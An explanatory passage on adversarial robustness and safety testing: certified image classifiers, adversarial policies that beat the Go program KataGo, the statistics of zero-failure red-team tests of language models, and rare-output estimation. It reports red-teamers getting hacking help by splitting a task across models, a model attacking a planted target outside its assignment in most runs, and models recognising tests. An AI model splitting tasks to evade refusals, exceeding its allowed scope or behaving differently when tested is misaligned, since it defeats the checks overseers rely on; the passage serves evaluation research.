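When all the copies get the same answer, going from 100,000 copies to a million increases the radius by only about 14%. The increase is usually even smaller when some answers disagree. If 99% of the copies get the answer A, the certified radius is about 2.29σ with 100,000 copies and about 2.31σ with a million. If p is exactly 0.99, the radius can't exceed 2.33σ, however many copies are used.

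Stronger noise can also increase the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 identified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for one with σ = 1. At the lower noise level, 49% of the images were both correctly classified and certified for a radius of 0.5. That radius is equivalent to changing one colour value by half its full range, or 100 values by about 5% each. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds.

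The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. The original could label 99.99% of an image's noisy copies "cat" but label the image itself "truck". The smoothed classifier would return "cat" with a large certified radius, but the original would still return "truck". A company that wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed classifier, which runs the original many times on every image. With 100 noisy copies per image, a prediction took only 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

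Each certificate also applies only to the area around one image, so a certified test set provides no guarantee about a new photograph outside all those areas. The classifier can compute a certificate for the new photograph, but this shows only that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier confidently wrong about an image will remain wrong throughout the certified area.

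### Certified and measured robustness in 2026

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which searches for them during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It gives no guarantee, so researchers measure the result by attacking the finished network. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

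RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks so that scores are comparable. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks from 2018 to 2024 on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list. Robustness has improved considerably since the ordinary network that scored 0%, but attacks still cause many errors. One defence in a comparison from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) classified about 86% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and between 48% and 60% under attack, depending on the method. The network was medium-sized, and these figures are not a record. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that even the most robust networks are still far less robust than human vision.

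Certified accuracy can underestimate a network's true accuracy on altered images, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. For the same network and size of alteration, the true accuracy lies between the certified and measured figures.

Since 2019, researchers have made progress with networks designed to have a small Lipschitz bound. No layer in these networks increases the distance between two inputs, so neither does the whole network, which gives it a Lipschitz bound of 1. Altering an input can then reduce the leading class's lead over any other class by at most √2 times the size of the alteration. If the lead is 0.5, no alteration smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can change the answer. Certifying an input this way takes one run of the network and involves no sampling risk.

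The restriction on the layers makes such networks harder to train, and until recently most were small. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this kind with one to two billion weights on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy for alterations with a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones. Accuracy was still rising with network size at that scale.

Their design avoids the attention layers used in transformers, because there is no limit on how fast such a layer's output can change over the whole input space. Researchers have built modified attention layers with such a limit, but as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier.

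## Go programs that lose in unusual positions

An adversarial example for an image classifier usually looks like an ordinary photograph. In the board game Go, a program much stronger than any human player made mistakes that even a beginner could avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines is called its number of visits.

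Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied the strongest version of KataGo available in mid-2022. They estimate that, with more than 128 visits per move, it plays better than any human. It had trained on about 57 million games against itself. Each game was also a test, because the result showed whether the network's estimates were right. If each game had 300 moves, these games contained at most 1.7 × 10^10 different positions, out of about 10^172 possible positions.

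### Capturing a loop of stones

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary first builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed loop, which the adversary then surrounds from outside and captures. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the stones, often one move before.

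| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. When they gave it a billion visits to find a move that would still win, it chose a losing move in all five.

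The adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and a team member who was new to the game beat it. It therefore wins by exploiting a particular fault in KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

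### Why millions of games missed the weakness

In self-play, KataGo controls both sides. If its network wrongly judges a loop to be safe, neither side has much reason to attack it, so the game can end without exposing the mistake. More self-play games can miss the mistake for the same reason. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that self-play may cause the weakness. They trained a new program by self-play and found that it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger.

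Playing strangely wasn't enough to expose the fault either. Wang and colleagues tried simple opponents that played at random, stuck to the edges of the board, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. None of them did well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. The researchers also knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses, although people had been playing against KataGo since 2019.

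The adversary found these positions by adaptive search. It began with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When choosing a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To do this, the adversary had to be able to run the network on any position, but it didn't need access to the network's weights.

An untrained adversary loses almost every game against KataGo, so wins and losses provide little guidance for training it. This resembles the earlier example with 20 switches, where 19 correct settings gave the same output as none. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Each time the adversary won often enough, they gave it a stronger opponent, eventually one that used 131,072 visits per move.

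Their first search found a different weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without tree search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers then searched again, against the protected version, and found the loop attack. The rule also forced KataGo to play in some positions where passing was the only good choice, and another adversary learned to exploit that.

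Training the loop adversary took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played against itself. (It took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, because KataGo's searches needed a lot of computation.) The choice of games therefore mattered far more than their number. However, the adversary's 97.3% win rate does not measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games, and someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may never see such a mistake.

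### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a loop attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. This puts its true win rate in that setting below about 6%, with 95% confidence. More games could have lowered that limit, but only for this adversary. After further training, a new version of the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a loop.

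Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first of the two, they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the retrained KataGo, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that the convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

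| Defence | Win rate of an earlier adversary | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Loop positions added, up to May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More positions added, up to May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

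The new adversaries did much better even though most of them faced a KataGo that searched more. Training the transformer's adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, which makes that result less striking. Still, changing the type of network did not remove the weakness.

The researchers also found a new kind of mistake in the December 2023 version of KataGo. An adversary could get it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so earlier searches, which had found other faults, had probably missed this one. After Wu added examples to the training data, the gift adversary won none of 200 games.

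Most of the other successful attacks still used loops, but the loops differed in size, location or the stones inside them. A human who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them, by capturing the group inside. KataGo didn't generalise in this way from its training. A Go player might therefore count a single unrepaired weakness where a developer counts a long series of repaired ones.

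### What a falling discovery rate shows

A comment in the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* said that KataGo might have one or two faults that extra training could remove, or there might always be another exploit, however many the developers fix. The later results make the first possibility less likely, but they don't establish the second.

Repairs do have lasting value. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired network could usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The repairs took 282 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with 5,114 days for the attacks. The benefit also shows in a complicated opening called the flying dagger, where Wu had trained KataGo on hand-made positions to fix a weakness. The transformer was trained without those positions, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the weakness seems to have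 returned when a professional played the opening against the transformer.

Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. If so, new attacks should become harder to find, and finding them less often would be some evidence of progress.

Suppose a team runs the same search 100 times against an unchanged program, and three of the runs each find a kind of failure that no other run finds. A standard statistical estimate gives the next run about a 3% chance of finding a new kind. This estimate is useful if future opponents will search in the same way. It doesn't put an upper limit on how many kinds remain unfound, because a million more, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up in a run, would add only 0.1 percentage points to that chance. A different search method might find some of them easily.

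Searches carried out between repairs are harder to interpret, since the program changes each time. In rounds five, six and eight of the nine-round experiment, the adversaries had little success once KataGo used 16 or more visits. But the ninth adversary, which trained longer than the others, beat the final network and also did well against the networks from those three rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the earlier searches had got stuck refining poor strategies. Without the ninth adversary, a tester might have concluded that KataGo was running out of weaknesses.

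The computing time needed to find an attack can be just as misleading. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of computing, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search. Beating the official versions from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 days of additional training. The May 2024 version took the least training to beat, even though it had trained on more examples of earlier attacks. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two figures mainly to a slower training schedule and bad luck in the attack on the December 2023 version.

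They define one kind of robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Testing can give only an upper limit on this figure, as with an image classifier's accuracy under attack.

A falling discovery rate is therefore good evidence only if the search would probably have found the remaining failures. That depends on how much computation the search uses, where it starts and what it rewards. Training an adversary only to win does little to make it find a second weakness once it can reliably exploit the first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that instead searches for varied situations in which game-playing programs fail, without training a new opponent.

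The rule for choosing moves also affects which failures a search can find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways of attacking models that predict the next move in a game. One attack chooses the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. Another chooses the legal move the model considers least likely. These attacks can lead to quite different positions, so finding no errors with one is limited evidence that the other would find none.

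The advantage of a directed search may also grow with the size of the game. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary chose which options to take away from programs trained by self-play. Such an adversary has more power than an opponent in Go, who can't forbid legal moves. In a family of simplified poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The programs did not recover with further training.

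Go programs also seem safer on small boards. Wu considers Go on an 8-by-8 board tentatively solved, and Tseng and colleagues found that their adversaries' characteristic attacks worked only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger. But the adversaries did little of their training on smaller boards, so this finding is weak evidence that programs have no such faults there.

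## Language-model safety tests that find no failures

The original Go adversary won none of 50 games against the repaired KataGo, which put its true win rate in that setting below about 6%. The same reasoning applies when developers test whether a language model helps with harmful requests, such as those for instructions to make a weapon. They give the model a set of these prompts and count the harmful replies. If there are none, they can use the number of prompts to estimate the highest failure rate the model is likely to have.

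Suppose the model fails on a share p of the prompts in the test distribution, and the tester draws n prompts from it independently. Each prompt has a probability of 1 − p of producing no failure, so the probability of no failures at all is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 299. A tester who sees 299 clean results can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, because a model that failed that often would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time.

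When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p clean tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean tests, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes 299,572. A run of 520 clean tests puts the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Estimating a rate far below 1/n requires some other kind of evidence.

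The probability that the failure rate is below a 95% confidence limit depends on how likely the tester thought different rates were before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, calculates how far a clean result should shift those earlier beliefs. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model fails at a rate p or at half that rate. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

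[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a test with no failures gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate over the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should then lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. Finding no failures is therefore much weaker evidence against a rare failure than against a common one.

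| Higher failure rate | Clean prompts needed to halve its odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should approve the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that requires a hundredfold cut. Testing can achieve this easily if an unsafe model would fail at a rate of 1 in 100, but it is very expensive if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

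Kaur also uses the formula to find which failure rates are too low to test with a given budget. Suppose a model has one of two failure rates, and one is twice the other. With at most 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no failures can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the boundary drops to about 0.7 in 100,000.

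On 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure both favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than either model would be expected to produce, so it supports the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. Kaur's claim that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure therefore compares how strongly the two results support the same conclusion. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a single failure favours the higher rate and multiplies its odds by 1.54.

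Kaur then applied these calculations to eight published test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time and a test the size of the largest suite (2,100 questions) 12% of the time.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, these suites would have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement, depending on their size. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

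The audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates, so it doesn't show which suites are good. One of the eight, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure whether a model refuses too often, so a perfect score on them wouldn't show how the model responds to harmful requests.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent draws, but people often write many prompts from one template or reword the same request several times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so these variants add less evidence than the same number of unrelated requests.

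A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, Anthropic describes a test of whether the model helps with covert influence campaigns. The test generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If a model passed all 160 conversations and they were independent, its failure rate would be below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. If all ten conversations from a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would count as only 16 independent trials, and that upper limit would rise to 17%. Generating a thousand conversations from each scenario wouldn't lower it, but adding scenarios would.

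Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Kaur notes that even a weak correlation matters. With ρ = 0.1, groups of ten make 520 prompts worth about 274 independent ones, which is no longer enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. Groups of 25 make them worth about 153. Putting these reduced numbers into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximate limit, but a more exact method also weakens the result.

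Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouped questions in real tests of Anthropic's models. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, which is equivalent to having about one ninth as many independent questions. The standard error was 1.9 times as large in a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, but only 10% larger in another reading test, so the number of prompts per group is not enough to predict how much precision is lost.

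This correction is harder when a test finds no failures, because the results can't show whether failures tend to occur together. The tester has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as the results of an older model that failed on some of the same prompts.

Running each prompt several times has a similar limit. Because the model picks words partly at random, repeated runs provide more information about that prompt, but not about others. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds, the same reduction as running three times as many questions once each.

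When a test samples several replies to each prompt, it is also important to state whether the developer counted prompts or replies. In Kaur's example, Claude 2, an older model, gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt but counted prompts, so the published figures don't show how often a user who sent one of those prompts would have received a harmful reply.

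Human testers usually choose each prompt after seeing the reply to the last one. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts this way has completed one trial, not 100. Such a trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose an expert would get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the expert gets no harmful help, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the dangerous model had a failure rate of 0.001 per prompt and the acceptable one 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 independent prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much.

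But if the expert would succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, one failed attempt reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure them, a tester needs models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Even then, success against a known weakness may not predict success against one that nobody has found. For example, the original Go adversary was a good test for the loop weakness it had learned to exploit, but a poor one for later variations.

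### Using a model in ways the test did not cover

Even if the test prompts are independent, deployment may still include inputs that the test distribution never produces, as discussed earlier. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model fails on exactly one kind of input, which is almost absent from the test distribution but makes up nearly all deployment inputs. Such a model can pass almost every test and still fail for almost every user. To rule this out, the tester needs some reason to think the test and deployment distributions are similar.

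For a less extreme case, suppose 99% of the inputs in deployment come from the test distribution and 1% are of a kind that the tester never tried. The model might fail on none of that 1% or on all of it. The table shows the highest failure rate in deployment that remains plausible after a test finds no failures.

| Clean tests | Limit for the tested kinds | Limit for all deployment inputs |
|---|---|---|
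| 299 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

More tests of the same kinds bring the last column closer to 1% but never below it. If the model receives a million inputs a day, up to 10,000 daily failures remain possible however long the tester continues. By contrast, after 2,995 clean tests of the usual kinds, another 299 clean tests of the missing kind would lower the overall limit from 1.10% to about 0.11%. (The confidence is slightly lower, because two limits now have to hold at once.)

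Testers can deliberately add a missing kind of input only if they know it exists. They don't need to know this if they can draw inputs at random from actual use, because 299 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one input of a kind that makes up 1% of use. The sample represents how people used the model when the testers collected it. A new product has no such sample, and people may change how they use a model once it can do new things.

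Single-prompt tests can miss failures that occur in long conversations. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic reports tests of how three earlier models responded to requests that could endanger children. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 all scored 100% on single harmful prompts. When a simulated user tried to steer them towards harm over several messages, they behaved appropriately throughout only 86%, 88% and 89% of the conversations, respectively. The two tests use different grading rules, so the scores are not directly comparable, but no number of additional single prompts would have shown how the models handled a long conversation.

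Those scores are for the models without any standing instructions. When Anthropic added the instructions it uses in its own app, Opus 5 scored 99% and Fable 5 scored 98% on the long conversations. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 in the app. A company that builds a product on one of these models may use different instructions, so the results from Anthropic's app may not apply to that product.

In November 2026, Anthropic warned about relying on single prompts. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's explanation that people extract harmful information by gradually escalating their requests, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

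Kaur also compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The test prompts don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks was available.

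### Clean results in system cards

Anthropic usually gives a margin of error with its results. On a broad set of harmful prompts, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%) without standing instructions, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the instructions used in the company's app.

The usual margin fails when a test finds no failures. For pass-or-fail results, the standard error is

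√(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of prompts that the model passed. When s is 1, the formula gives zero however small the test was. On the long child-safety conversations, Anthropic reports 84% (± 6%) for Fable 5.1 without standing instructions and 100%, with no margin, in the company's app. If the 6% is an ordinary 95% margin, the test had roughly 140 conversations. A clean result on 140 independent conversations still allows a failure rate of about 2%. The formula is also unreliable when failures are merely rare. For single prompts about child safety, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends above 100%.

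Whether a test finds failures can depend on what counts as one. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to make it help attack computer systems. The testers never obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, they obtained one by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own. The test therefore found no failures if only a complete attack by Fable 5.1 counts, but four if any attack it contributed to counts.

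If the 6,500 requests had been independent, finding no failures would have put the failure rate below about one in 2,200. But the testers adapted their requests as they went, so they completed far fewer than 6,500 independent trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with no failures that is strong evidence for the narrow claim that Astra behaves differently from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target, outside the assignment, in the equipment that ran the test. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. If Astra were as likely as Sol to mount such an attack, the chance of seeing none in ten independent runs would be about 1 in 3,200, so even a small test could reveal the difference.

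OpenAI cautions that this doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit on what it may do. The test involved only two planted targets, both in unusually hard exercises. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain more fully that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings. Another of OpenAI's reasons for caution is that the model showed signs of recognising some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs.

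OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to an AI assistant. Astra triggered about 53% fewer warnings than the earlier model for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. These tasks are much more realistic than invented prompts, but OpenAI warns that they differ from its customers' tasks.

### What behavioural tests can support

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model is safe. Tests can show that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to, because someone may later find a better way to use it. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. After another team connected it to better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its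 first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart see a further problem with models that act on their own. A developer wants to know what such a model would do in situations that have never arisen, but nobody can draw a random sample of those situations. A planted target like the one in OpenAI's test can reveal bad behaviour, but they argue that it can never provide robust evidence of good behaviour. Testers may also fail to think of a danger and so never test for it.

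Some useful claims don't require predicting behaviour in every situation. The zero-failure bound concerns the average failure rate over a stated distribution, and it holds for any fixed network, whether or not anyone understands how the network works. A developer who draws 3,000 conversations at random from a week of actual use, and correctly finds no harmful replies, has good evidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations that week contained a harmful reply. Kaur also rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless.

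Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They agree that results on a sample of tasks can predict results on other tasks from the same set, but object that real-world tasks don't come from a standard set. For example, the better supporting software for GPT-4 Turbo changed the inputs that reached the model. The low score may have been accurate for the original setup, but it was a poor guide to how the model would perform with the new software.

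The disagreement therefore matters less for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, since developers can sample that use and repeat the test as the use changes. An average failure rate is much less useful when someone is looking for failures on purpose. A prompt that causes a failure but turns up only once in a million random tests would rarely affect ordinary users, but an attacker who finds it can reuse and share it.

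Barnett and Thiergart think tests for deliberate misuse could work in principle if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can give testers advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training or permission to retrain it for a dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them.

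## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of producing that reply, so a tester who sees none can't tell this model from one that fails once in a trillion queries. But a billion uses should produce about 1,000 dangerous replies. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate takes about three million test queries without a dangerous reply.

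Besides counting failures, a tester may be able to measure which inputs bring the network closer to failing, how close its internal values come to failure, or how much probability it gives to a dangerous reply that it did not produce. Researchers have used each of these measurements to estimate failure rates far too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution and q(x) its probability under a new distribution that the tester chooses. The failure rate under p is the average, over inputs drawn from q, of

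[p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the network fails on x and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a network takes six-digit codes, the test distribution makes every digit equally likely, and the network fails only on 777777. Its failure rate is one in a million. A tester who suspects that 7s cause trouble draws each digit as a 7 half the time and as each of the other nine digits with probability 1/18. The failing code then appears about once in 64 draws, and the tester counts each appearance as (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064 of a failure to correct for drawing it more often. In 10,000 draws the tester should see about 156 failures, which gives an estimate of about one in a million with a typical error of 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 160 million draws to be as precise.

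Suppose the network also fails on 222222, so the true rate is two in a million. The new distribution produces that code only once in 34 million draws. Nearly every test of 10,000 draws will miss it and give an estimate of half the true rate, with the same small margin of error as before. About one test in 3,400 will include it. That failure counts as 1.8^6, or about 34, failures and raises the estimate to 0.34%, about 1,700 times too high. The average over all possible tests still equals the true rate, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

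The tester in this example guessed that 7s were dangerous. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) developed two ways to find a good distribution of inputs to sample from when testing small language models. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Hilton always took the model's top-scoring token, so only the input was random, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token score highest.

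One method treats each input position separately, using the network's weights to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's score. It then draws tokens with higher estimates more often. The other method takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The walk can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two matching tokens at the end. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Such a search can show that a failure exists, and weighting the sampled failures by p(x)/q(x) gives an estimate of how common failures are.

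### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a rare output occurs even if the tester never finds an input that causes it, whereas importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. The tester runs the network on ordinary inputs, records its internal values (called activations), fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the output.

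The simplest version of Wu and Hilton's method uses the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Suppose the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2. The target comes out on top when the gap reaches zero, five standard deviations above the average. If the gap follows a normal distribution, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, and a few thousand runs are enough to calculate it. But a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2 would make the estimate nearly ten times higher. More runs would give a more accurate standard deviation, but they wouldn't show whether the normal curve is still right so far from the average, where there are no data.

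A second version splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part. Suppose the target output appears only when both parts strongly favour it. If the first part does so in ten of 10,000 runs and the second part does so in ten other runs, the target never appears in the actual runs. It would appear in 100 of the 100 million possible pairs, which gives an estimate of one in a million.

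This works if the two parts are independent. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and then the network would produce some of the paired combinations more or less often than the calculation assumes. When Wu and Hilton gave this method many more runs than its normal budget, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. The remaining error came from assuming independence, so more runs could not remove it.

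### Results on small models

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, and English and Spanish words. They drew each token independently at random, so most inputs were not meaningful text. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. For each distribution, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

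The score for each estimate is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high scores about 1.48, and one 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high scores about 2.62.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
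| Activation extrapolation, pairing the two parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Activation extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The last row represents ordinary sampling, which would almost never produce these tokens within the budget. Importance sampling performed best on average for every model. Both kinds of activation extrapolation also beat ordinary sampling, although the normal curve barely did. The random walk was clearly ahead on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The ranking varied by distribution, and for Spanish words in the one-layer model, the pairing method beat both kinds of importance sampling.

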